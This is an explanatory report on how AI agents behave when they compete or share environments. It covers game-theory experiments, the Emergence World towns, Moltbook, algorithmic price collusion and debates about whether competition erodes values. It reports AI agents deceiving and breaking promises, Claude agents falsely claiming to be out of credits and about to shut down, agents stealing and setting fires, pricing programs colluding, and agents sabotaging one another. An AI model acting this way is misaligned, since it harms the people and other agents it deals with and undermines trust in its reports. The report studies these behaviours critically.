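Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all running on the model Kimi K2, write programs that could read each other's code. The programs played ten rounds, then each agent saw the other's program and wrote a new version of its own, for ten versions in all. One type of agent sought the highest payoff without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, a second could use deception, and a third simply sought the highest payoff. The deceptive agents tried more tricks but did not substantially outscore their opponents.

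The average payoffs from these games predicted which type would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators and a population of deceivers were each stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid, gain a point for each coin of their own colour, and lose two points whenever the other player takes one. The simple payoff-seekers displaced both other types in this game.

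Most agents made little lasting use of their ability to read code. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first version, then relied increasingly on the opponent's past behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple rules similar to tit-for-tat. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the stronger guarantees that theorists hope to get from readable programs. Its agents also had perfect access to each other's code, which real rivals might refuse to give.

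### What messages change

Messages can help agents recover from mistakes, but they can also help an agent that lies. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, studied both effects with Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. In each game, two agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, and one move in ten was switched to the opposite of the agent's choice. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

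Each agent's instructions gave it a persona. A neutral agent sought a high payoff. A deceptive agent could mislead its opponent for its own gain. A benevolent agent valued both players' payoffs equally and avoided deception, but would defend itself against exploitation.

After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22 per cent of the time with messages, up from 9 per cent without them. Neutral and benevolent agents almost always kept their promises to cooperate, while deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of theirs. The table shows what each persona on the left earned per round against each kind of partner. The paper doesn't say whether these games included messages, but the figures fit its forecast for games that did.

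| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Replicator dynamics uses the payoffs in this table to forecast each persona's share of the population. Suppose each persona starts with a third. Neutral agents then earn (2.33 + 1.55 + 1.84) / 3, or about 1.91, while deceptive agents earn 1.59 and benevolent agents 1.97, for an average of 1.82. Multiplying each share by its payoff and dividing by the average gives a next generation that is 35 per cent neutral, 29 per cent deceptive and 36 per cent benevolent. Benevolent agents earn the most against every kind of partner, so their share keeps growing until they make up the whole population.

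A population of benevolent agents would be less cooperative than its name suggests. Benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 33 per cent of rounds, even with messages. They earn 1.90 with each other, less than the 2.33 that neutral agents earn together. Selection could still replace a neutral population with a benevolent one, because a benevolent agent earns 2.34 with a neutral partner, 0.01 more than a neutral agent would.

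Such a small margin could easily be due to chance, so Tirapongprasert and colleagues repeated the forecast with 2,000 random resamples of their games. With messages, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70 per cent of the resamples, and deceptive agents died out. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86 per cent and an all-deceptive one in 26 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because some resamples had more than one stable outcome. The evidence that messages hurt deceivers in this game is therefore stronger than the evidence that benevolent agents would replace neutral ones.

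In a four-player game, messages helped deceivers instead. Each agent could harvest apples or clean up pollution. Cleaning earned nothing but kept the apples growing. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the others' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each. Deceptive agents had promised to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which they harvested. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish a liar by defecting against it, but in this game the cleaners couldn't keep the apples from one harvester without also harming themselves.

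### From a few agents to hundreds

Larger groups can make cooperation harder even when nobody lies. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 4 to 256 players in three games: a public goods game, a game that required enough contributors to prevent a disaster, and a game with a shared resource that regrew. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for selfish users and for users who cared about the group, then turned the strategies into programs. The programs played 20 rounds without communicating and were told only how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

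When a model's strategies played only one another, the results depended on the game. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, while GPT's selfish groups came close to the worst possible result. But in the shared-resource game, groups of 64 using only Gemini's group-minded strategies achieved just half of the possible welfare.

Willis and colleagues studied selection by simulating 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows the final share of group-minded users, then welfare on a scale from the worst possible result (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

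| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% group-minded, 65% welfare | 11% group-minded, 4% welfare |
| **Preventing a disaster** | 18% group-minded, 57% welfare | 9% group-minded, 23% welfare |
| **Shared resource** | 56% group-minded, 91% welfare | 19% group-minded, 15% welfare |

Group size affects cooperation in the public goods game. Each unit a player contributes becomes 2 units, which the whole group shares equally. The player gets back 0.5 units in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so its net loss rises from 0.5 to about 0.97. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and their high earnings then encourage others to copy them.

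Selfish users of GPT-5.4 Mini made up 65 per cent of the population in the public goods game with groups of 64, and 80 per cent in the disaster game. Yet this model's aggressive strategies almost never took over in Zúñiga Bolívar's plain two-player game. Retaliation affects only the defector in a two-player game but hurts everyone in a large group.

A larger population can have the opposite effect if the groups within it stay small. Huynh and colleagues simulated selection among their five models in their six-player game. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped paying in the last round. All six players face the same outcome, so whoever pays least always ends up with the most. At a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, the models favoured by selection reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for models picked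 at random.

When 30 agents mixed in random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, while Qwen still won at low risk. Agents also competed with members of other groups, so a model that made its own group fail could fall behind. Huynh and colleagues describe a 2026 study, co-written by Vallinder and Hughes, in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups.

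These simulations assume that people copy whatever earns most and ignore loyalty, the cost of switching and their own values, so they are better at showing the direction of competitive pressure than at predicting how large its effect will be.

### Familiar games and short horizons

Language models' training data probably includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, including advice to play tit-for-tat. In Zúñiga Bolívar's tests, disguising the game increased aggressive takeovers for all eight models, from an average of 5 per cent to 16 per cent. The models may therefore cooperate partly because they recognise the game. But the disguise also made them write strategies for one situation and then translate them to another, which could have made the strategies worse. Similarly, honest cooperators succeeded in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the Coin Game, which could be because the Coin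 Game is less familiar or because it is harder.

Some changes of wording have little effect. Four of Huynh and colleagues' five models paid almost the same amounts when the researchers rephrased the rules, and *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that its division of models into selfish and altruistic types held across different prompts. Changing an agent's stated goal had much larger effects, so tests with one fixed goal may be a poor guide to how agents behave when they work for owners who want different things.

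Cooperation can also decline near the end of a game. In Yao and colleagues' ten-round games, agents began to defect in the ninth round and stopped cooperating in the tenth. Similarly, Qwen tended to skip the final payment in Huynh and colleagues' game. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30 games.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues kept the last round unknown by telling their agents that each round had a 70 per cent chance of being followed by another. With their payoffs, cooperating with a partner that never forgives a defection is in an agent's own interest if that chance is at least 50 per cent, so even a selfish agent had reason to cooperate. Agents that expect to deal with each other for years would have a stronger reason, but their mistakes would also have more time to build up and their habits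 more time to drift. Experiments lasting days or weeks, such as Emergence World, are better suited to testing these effects.

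## What happens when AI agents share an environment for days or weeks?

Over days or weeks, some groups of AI agents have governed themselves peacefully, while others have fought or died out. The outcome depended heavily on which models ran the agents, and the same model could behave very differently among other models than among copies of itself. The main evidence comes from Emergence World, a set of simulated towns that the New York company Emergence AI ran in March and April 2026.

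### Earlier simulated societies

In 2023, Stanford researchers put 25 agents in a simulated village called Smallville for 48 hours. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), the agents made friends, met at a pub and, after a researcher suggested a Valentine's Day party, asked each other out. Project Sid, which the company Altera ran in 2024, put much larger groups into the video game Minecraft. Its agents took up specialised jobs and spread a religion. In one test they could vote to change their tax law, and a few persuasive agents who opposed the tax got it lowered. But Project Sid lasted only four hours of real time, and both projects used models from a single company.

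The British non-profit AI Digest runs AI Village, where 15 agents work together on real tasks. By June 2026 the project had been running for 435 days, in four-hour sessions. The agents mostly cooperate, though the organisers have also seen deception and frustration. When an agent running on GPT struggled with a video game the group had built, one running on DeepSeek began demanding progress reports every 30 seconds. AI Digest's co-founder Adam Binksmith told Shaastra that the project resembles an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study. Nobody holds conditions constant, so it is hard to tell why the agents behave as they do.

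### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment, with five towns that differed only in the models behind their residents. Ten agents lived in each town for 15 days. In four towns, a single model ran all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini.

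Each agent had a role, such as explorer or conflict mediator, a lasting memory, and more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, writing and paying others. Its energy fell constantly, and it died if the energy ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents could earn by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on grants. They could also steal credits, punch each other and set fire to buildings, although their instructions described all of these as criminal. Any agent could propose a law at the town hall, and the law passed if 70 per cent of the agents voted for it. Agents could vote to amend the constitution, create a new agent or remove an existing one.

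The table combines figures from Akkil and colleagues with figures from Emergence AI's own announcement, *Emergence World*. The Grok town's votes come from IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| **Gemini** | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate turnout, 55–85% in favour |
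| **Mixed** | 3 of 10 | 352 | Highest turnout, close to 55% in favour |
| **Grok** | None, after about 4 days | 183 | 10 proposals, 80% approval |
| **GPT-5-mini** | None, within 7 days | 2 | No votes |

Low crime did not guarantee survival. The GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes but died because they neglected to keep themselves alive, while all ten Gemini agents survived despite 683 crimes.

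Claude's town was the only one where every agent survived and there was no crime. On the first day, its agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Their instructions warned them against approving every proposal, but they rarely voted against one, a pattern Emergence AI calls a rubber stamp.

The Claude agents also lied more times than those in any other town. In 18 confirmed cases, an agent told a neighbour that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, when records showed it still had some. Sending the same plea to five neighbours counted as five cases, so there were fewer separate lies. Claude's agents also had more time to lie. Grok's agents had four confirmed cases in about four days, which is nearly the same daily rate as Claude's.

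### The same model in mixed company

Some models behaved differently in the mixed town, which is the result that matters most for a world of many different agents. Akkil and colleagues compared the share of each model's actions that broke the rules in its own town with the share in the mixed one.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok** | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| **Gemini** | 5.3% | 4.2% |
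| **GPT-5-mini** | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| **Claude** | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok changed the most. Its three agents in the mixed town committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 expected at the rate in Grok's own town. Akkil told Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others in the next hour, and that crime spreads between agents in the same way.

The records from Grok's town fit this explanation. An agent named Blackbox punched another agent, Anchor, which punched back within the same minute. About an hour later a third agent, Flora, stole from Anchor, and by the end of the day five agents had committed violations. Two tit-for-tat players can similarly get stuck retaliating against each other after a single mistake. An equally aggressive agent might do much less damage among neighbours that don't hit back.

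Another possible explanation is that the agents had different roles. Grok filled all ten roles in its own town but only three in the mixed one, and some roles were more likely to lead to trouble than others. The conflict mediator's instructions included using physical confrontations, for example, and Gemini had that role in the mixed town. A fairer test would compare the same three roles in both towns. Even that might not be conclusive, because Gemini's conflict mediator committed only three violations, while two other Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237.

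The evidence about Claude is weaker than Emergence AI's announcement suggests. The company says that Claude agents took up intimidation and theft when they shared a world with agents running on other models, and that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Only one of the two Claude agents, Kade, broke any rules, and it did so three times in 4,122 actions. On day 10, Kade threatened a Gemini agent named Flora once and stole from Flora twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice.

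Kade's behaviour looks more like retaliation than copying. Nobody in Claude's own town was setting fires, so the Claude agents there had nothing to retaliate against. Even a cooperative strategy such as tit-for-tat retaliates, so Kade's response doesn't necessarily mean its values had changed. But Kade's retaliation on day 10 didn't deter Flora, who had burned three buildings on day 4 and burned twelve on day 12.

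A model's behaviour among its own copies may be a poor guide to how it behaves among other models. It is still unclear how much of the difference comes from imitation, retaliation or the roles.

### How far to trust the towns

Emergence AI ran each town several times and reports that the general pattern held, but it published figures from only one representative run of each. The agents in a town react to one another, so thousands of actions in one run are closer to a single observation than to thousands of independent ones. Each town also has only ten residents, so one agent that keeps setting fires can change the result for everybody.

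The published crime counts for the mixed town also disagree, with 352 in the company's announcement and 237 in the paper's breakdown by agent. Crime there rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest might reflect growing restraint. A simpler explanation, given in the announcement, is that seven of the ten agents had died by then.

The towns' rules were also artificial. Agents needed influence as well as energy, and their instructions listed punching and intimidation as ways to gain influence, even though the same passage described physical violence as criminal. The designers included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. Claude's agents had the same instructions and committed no crimes, so the instructions can't explain the differences between towns, but they may well have raised the overall level of violence.

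To keep costs down, Akkil and colleagues did not use the developers' flagship models, and much stronger models have come out since. Another problem is that the company was studying its own platform. It concludes that AI agents need formally verified safeguards, which are software limits mathematically proven to be impossible for an agent to break, but it did not test such safeguards in any of the five towns.

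Reading these towns as miniature human societies is also risky. James He, whose company Artificial Societies simulates how groups of people respond to news and policies, told Shaastra that models learn from the internet, where people treat each other very differently than they do in person.

### Trading and pricing programs

Simpler programs have been interacting in real markets for years, and on 6 May 2010 they helped cause the "flash crash" in American share prices. US regulators traced the crash to a large investor's program selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and then rapidly traded them among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster.

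In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The contracts' price fell more than 5 per cent in less than five minutes. Then an automatic safeguard stopped trading in them for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Investigators later found that a trader in London had also been placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and economists still disagree about how much each factor contributed. A crash could happen without anyone intending it, because each program followed a rule that worked well enough under ordinary conditions.

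Pricing programs can also reach a stable arrangement that benefits their owners and harms everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two simple learning programs compete as sellers. In each round, each program chose one of 15 prices based on the previous prices, gradually learning which choices were most profitable. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate, but they still learned to charge prices that raised their profits roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

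To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both returned to their earlier prices. The programs had learned to punish a price cut and then forgive it, much as successful strategies do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here cooperation meant higher prices for customers.

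Pricing programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years, so critics doubted that the programs could learn this in a real market. But in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues found that sellers running on GPT-4 reached high prices within a few hundred rounds, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high the prices went.

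Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2020 working paper, they found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose by about 28 per cent if both adopted the software and did not rise if only one did. The stations had not announced when they adopted it, so the researchers inferred the dates from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. The result still fits the pattern in the mixed town, since the effect of a station's software depended on what the rival station was using.

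### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days its agents appeared to have founded a religion based on crustaceans, declared humanity obsolete and begun inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity."

People were behind much of this activity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Agents on the site normally wake on a schedule, so irregular gaps between posts suggest that a person is prompting them. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Security researchers also found that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human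 accounts.

Timing is an imperfect test, because technical faults can also make an agent's posts irregular. A 44-hour shutdown provided a partial check. Agents could return only after someone logged them back in, so those with attentive owners should have come back first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it ended, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall.

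Moltbook had very little open conflict. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days and classed only 0.01 per cent of the links between comments and posts as conflicts. But the agents barely interacted. More than 91 per cent of those that started a discussion never returned to it, and only 3.3 per cent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human networks. The agents also kept no memory from one session to the next. They had little chance to build trust or to retaliate, so the lack of conflict is weak evidence that they can live together peacefully.

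Much of the agents' behaviour on Moltbook came from a checklist that each agent regularly downloaded from the site and followed. General advice to upvote good posts had no effect until the site made it a step on the checklist. Whoever wrote the checklist could therefore change what thousands of agents did at once, which made Moltbook closer in this respect to a single power than to the society of independent agents it appeared to be.

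Researchers disagree about whether the agents influenced one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that they hardly adapted to each other and that none gained lasting influence. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. Human owners could have produced some of this behaviour, because the study covers the same early weeks in which Li found so much human involvement. These findings are also hard to reconcile with Zerhoudi and colleagues' finding that 92.5 per cent of communities covered every topic in roughly equal proportions.

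Agents with a common task may coordinate much more closely. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that such agents worked together through a shared message board in a 2026 evaluation.

### From weeks to centuries

A short experiment can show that an arrangement fails quickly, but it can't show that one will last. Four days were enough to show that the agents in Grok's town could not survive under its rules. Claude's town stayed orderly for 15 days, but that is much weaker evidence of stability than Grok's four days are of failure. If a town like Claude's collapsed at random about once a year on average, a 15-day run would still end without a collapse 96 per cent of the time, and ten such runs would all do so 66 per cent of the time.

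The towns also left out reproduction, the process that matters most over long periods. Agents could die, but successful ones could not multiply, and no town added a new resident. The mixed town came closest, when its survivors voted to create an agent called Lux. The town hall recorded the decision as carried out, and two residents wrote Lux a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. Because no agent left descendants, the experiment can't show which kinds of agent would spread over many generations.

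Markets provide a longer record, but people kept changing the rules. After the flash crash, American regulators began pausing trading in individual shares whose prices moved too fast. So the years since then show how trading programs behave when people can still step in and repair the system. Forecasting centuries ahead would also require predicting whether anyone would still have that power.

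## Does competition destroy what is valuable, or produce it?

Competition can do both. Humans developed friendship, play and a sense of fairness while competing to survive, so competition doesn't always destroy what people value. But those traits spread because they helped humans survive and reproduce, and they might not help AI agents in the same way.

### The argument that competition destroys value

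Bostrom set out an early version of the pessimistic argument in 2004. Scott Alexander gave it its best-known form in the 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which takes its title from an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. The argument has three premises:

1. Agents multiply until there are only just enough resources to support them.
2. Under those conditions, any trait that makes an agent less likely to survive and multiply disappears.
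3. The things people value make an agent less likely to survive and multiply.

If all three are true, competition eventually removes everything people value.

Alexander imagines rats that settle on an island with plenty of food. At first they have time to make art. They breed until the island can't feed any more of them, and then some rats give up art to spend more time looking for food. Those rats are slightly more likely to survive, so their share of the population grows each generation until no rat makes art. This can happen even if every rat likes art.

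The first premise describes the Malthusian trap, an idea that *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) traces to Thomas Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). The last two centuries seem to refute it, because living standards rose while the population grew. Bostrom thinks this may be a temporary exception. Humans reproduce slowly, and many have fewer children than they could support, because evolution gave them a desire for sex and for raising children but no strong desire to have as many descendants as possible. AI agents could copy themselves almost instantly. If an economy doubled every year while its population of agents doubled every month, average income after a year would be 1/2,048 of its original level, unless the agents ran out of money for copies first.

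Even a small reproductive disadvantage is enough for the second premise if it lasts. Suppose half the agents in a population make art at the start, and these artists leave 1 per cent fewer copies than the others in each generation. After 1,000 generations, there is one artist for about every 23,000 other agents. If agents copied themselves once a day, this would take less than three years. The calculation assumes that the disadvantage stays the same however rare artists become.

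The third premise is the most disputed. Bostrom supports it with a scenario in which uploads, which are copies of human minds running on computers, hand over more and more of their functions to specialised modules. Modules that followed a common standard could work with more partners and earn more. Minds that used these modules would be more efficient, and over time they would displace any upload that still did everything itself.

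Bostrom admits that these modules might have to fit together so closely that human-like minds remain the most efficient arrangement. He argues that nobody has good reason to be confident that evolution will keep leading somewhere good, but he doesn't predict that competition will destroy what people value.

### What has held competition back so far

Alexander gives four reasons why human life isn't already like life on the crowded island. People have spare resources, so they can use some on things that bring no competitive advantage. Physical limits also matter, since even a ruthless slave owner gets less work from people who can't eat or sleep. Firms have to please customers and attract workers. Finally, governments, customs and agreements stop some kinds of competition.

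Alexander's example of a coffee plantation shows how easily the third restraint can fail. The owner has to grow coffee that customers like and pay wages workers will accept. If a pesticide raises the harvest but makes customers ill, and they don't know why, the owner can profit by harming them. If a machine picks coffee more cheaply than people do, the owner no longer has to offer anyone decent work. Alexander fears that technology will weaken the first three restraints, leaving coordination as the main defence.

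Carlsmith objects that the essay doesn't clearly distinguish between two kinds of competition. One is negative-sum competition, which the rats could end by agreeing to limit breeding. The other is competition with rats that want only to multiply.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a point-by-point reply to the essay, argues that it exaggerates how ruthless competition is. People usually deal with each other repeatedly, most care at least a little about others, and few markets are so competitive that a firm must sacrifice everything else to survive. PayPal and its rival X.com, for instance, merged in 2000 instead of continuing to compete. The reply also suggests that the rats could divide the island into private plots, whose owners could each limit their own numbers and keep making art.

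These points are more convincing when applied to people than to agents that can copy themselves. The private plots protect the artists only if the other rats respect property, as the reply acknowledges. The reply also notes that birth rates in rich countries have fallen below two children per woman, but this decline depends on the human traits Bostrom describes. If just one agent in a thousand copied itself as often as its resources allowed, its copies could soon outnumber everyone else.

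### The argument that competition produces value

In a talk in December 2025, Millidge asked whether intense competition has the effects that Alexander fears. The sea contains an enormous variety of plankton, even though they compete for sunlight and nutrients in much the same water, where one might expect a single best type to displace all the others.

Millidge gives several reasons why competition produces variety. Energy that an organism uses for one ability isn't available for another, so no type can be best at everything. Putting more energy into the same ability also usually brings smaller and smaller gains. Each new species creates opportunities for others, such as its predators. Frequency-dependent selection adds to the variety, because the more common a type becomes, the more its rivals gain by adapting to it.

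Plankton show that competition needn't make everything the same, but they presumably don't value anything. Millidge's argument about values rests on humans and other social animals. Affection and friendship give an animal allies when it is in trouble. Play and curiosity lead it to try new things and learn from them. Anger makes it punish cheats, and envy makes it resist anyone becoming too powerful. Human societies then developed ideas such as honour, charity and justice, which helped large groups cooperate and which each generation could teach the next. If everything people value were a handicap, creatures with these values could not have evolved under competition.

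Bostrom had already identified a weakness in arguments from past success. If life died out on 99.9 per cent of planets before intelligence evolved, all intelligent observers would live on the remaining planets and could look back on a long history of progress. The existence of humans therefore shows that competition can produce friendship, but not how often it does.

This bias doesn't account for all of Millidge's evidence. Cooperation evolved separately in many animals that human existence didn't depend on, so it is probably not a rare accident on Earth. But all those animals had limited brains and mortal bodies, and none could make an exact adult copy of itself in seconds.

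Millidge and Alexander also disagree about spare resources. Alexander thinks they make room for art, love and philosophy. Millidge thinks that when competition eases, traits drift at random, and most random changes make things worse. For example, a peaceful population can drift from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and lose its defences against cheats. But people don't use their spare time at random. Someone with a free afternoon can choose to play music. Competition may have helped to create the love of music, and spare resources let people act on it.

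### Would AI agents meet Millidge's conditions?

Millidge doesn't expect competition to produce cooperative values everywhere, and lists six conditions that it needs.

| Condition | Why it matters | What might differ among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar power** | Agents can join forces against a cheat | One agent might become too strong for any alliance |
| **Gains from trade** | Cooperation has to benefit both sides | Agents with narrow, opposed goals might have little to trade |
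| **Possible defection** | Many values exist to prevent cheating | Agents might monitor each other so well that nobody can cheat |
| **Memory and reputation** | Agents can avoid known cheats | Agents could remember every past dealing |
| **Communication** | Agents need to reach agreements | Agents could share their internal states directly, without using words |
| **Limited computation** | Simple moral rules save working out every case | Agents might calculate exactly when cheating pays |

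Memory and communication look like the easiest conditions to meet, though agents don't get them automatically. Agents on Moltbook, for example, kept no memory between sessions. Gains from trade depend more on what the agents want. People want many different things at different times, which gives them plenty to trade. But an agent that wants only paper clips and another that wants only staples may compete for the same steel.

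Power is harder to predict. Millidge points out that an agent can be stronger than any other single agent but weaker than all of them together. The others could then restrain it if they united in time.

Millidge's argument requires that agents can defect and have limited computation. This is a problem for the argument, because agents that don't meet these conditions could cooperate more without needing values. If agents could read each other's thoughts, they would have little use for honesty or for anger at liars. If an agent could work out every consequence of cheating, it might conclude that cheating is never in its interest. Such agents could live in peace, but they would be following a calculation and would cheat if the answer changed. Millidge acknowledges both possibilities. AI agents with these abilities may therefore be more likely to cooperate but less likely to have human-like values.

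In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives a reason to think the limit on computation will last. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game could unfold in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, far too many for any computer to examine. Real life has even more possibilities. Any intelligent agent therefore needs something like values to decide what deserves attention.

This supports part of Millidge's case. But an agent can follow a rule of thumb without caring about anyone. A trader might have a rule never to cheat regular customers, then drop it after learning that one is about to go bankrupt. Agents may always need such rules and still lack the lasting concern for others that people value.

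### Cooperation without friendship

An agent that cares about its partner and one that cooperates only for its own benefit can behave the same way for years. The difference appears when cooperating no longer benefits the second agent, as in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma where defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 3.

Suppose a caring agent values each point its partner earns at 0.7 of a point of its own. If its partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 to it and defecting is worth 5, so it cooperates even in the last round. A purely strategic agent would defect in that round. If the two play each other then, the strategic agent earns 5 points and the caring agent earns 0. The caring agent would cooperate even if it saw the defection coming, because its partner's 5 points are worth 3.5 to it, while mutual defection is worth only 1.7.

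Humans form real friendships, even though selection would seem to favour the strategic agent. The economist Robert Frank's explanation, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), is that emotions such as love and guilt can benefit the people who have them, because others look for partners who won't cheat even when they could. If caring agents can recognise each other and refuse to deal with anyone else, they earn 3 each in the last round, while two strategic agents earn 1 each.

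AI agents might find an easier way to earn the same trust. If an agent can prove that its program will keep a bargain, its partner doesn't need to know whether the agent cares. Bostrom makes a similar point about display. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry such a burden, and some human art and humour may also have evolved as ways of showing off. Advanced agents might keep such activities as displays, but Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt it. Many displays exist to attract mates, and digital minds need not reproduce sexually. Auditors could inspect an agent directly, much as lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive suits. Displays can also be worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige by publicly destroying their own wealth.

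A company can cooperate with others, keeping its contracts and protecting its reputation, without feeling anything. But Bostrom observes that people usually value companies only for what they do for beings that can feel. If only company-like agents remained, they could cooperate successfully and the world could still be what Bostrom calls an uninhabited society.

### Cooperation among the strong

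Cooperation also tends to protect only those who have something to offer or can cause trouble. Rome's patricians compromised with the plebeians because they needed them, and the Concert of Europe kept the peace among the great powers while letting them crush weaker peoples. Humans became very good at cooperating with each other, yet they kill tens of billions of farm animals a year. Millidge's first condition suggests the same limit, since cooperative values that develop among agents of similar power may never extend to anyone much weaker.

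People sometimes help those who can't help them in return. They look after strangers with severe disabilities, and many countries have laws against cruelty to animals. This suggests that values that began as aids to cooperation can extend beyond self-interest. But much of this help depends on having resources to spare, so such concern might not survive if every agent were struggling to pay for its own computing.

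### Selection for usefulness

Like Millidge, Heylighen starts from the idea that human values come from evolution, but describes the results less favourably. In this account, a value is an internal substitute for natural selection. For example, a dislike of bitterness makes an animal spit out a berry that might otherwise kill it. Evolution gradually added more such mechanisms, from pain and fear to the ability to imagine a danger before meeting it. Because organisms compete for the same resources, natural selection also promoted selfishness, and in social animals a drive for dominance. Heylighen sees the same drive in the human pursuit of wealth, power and status.

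Heylighen is nevertheless optimistic about today's AI, because developers and users select systems that are useful to them. Language models also absorb human values from their training text, so they tend to produce answers people find acceptable. On this view, current AI has no drive of its own to survive or dominate, and is more likely to flatter its users than to overpower them.

This reassurance depends on people continuing to select the agents. If agents could earn their own income and pay for their own copies, the most common agents would be those that earned the most and copied themselves the most, whether or not anyone found them useful. Even selection for usefulness might not help everyone, because an agent can serve its owner by exploiting other people. Agents can also fight without having a drive for power. In Anthropic's tests, agents sabotaged each other's work after receiving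 incompatible instructions.

### What a world of growth-only agents might contain

Even if the pessimists are right about where competition leads, the result might still have some value. Carlsmith considers what would remain in a world where selection constantly favoured agents that pursue only growth.

Such agents would probably be highly intelligent. They would have to build spacecraft, solve unfamiliar problems and outwit rivals, so they would keep learning. A simple self-copying machine might spread without much intelligence, but it would have trouble against competitors that could think.

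It is much less certain whether they would be conscious. Carlsmith thinks consciousness might come with any mind that can model itself and the world. If so, these agents would have it. Heylighen argues that feelings also require a lifelike process that must constantly maintain itself and can fail. Today's AI lacks this, so on Heylighen's view a population of agents built in the same way could fill a galaxy and feel nothing. Agents that had to maintain themselves to survive might come closer to meeting the requirement.

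If competing AI agents were conscious, their lives might be good or bad. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns against assuming that a digital mind would hate constant work just because a human would. Carlsmith thinks agents might feel pleasure when they get what they want, but considers this harder to argue for than the claim that they are conscious. A world of such agents might also contain a great deal of suffering.

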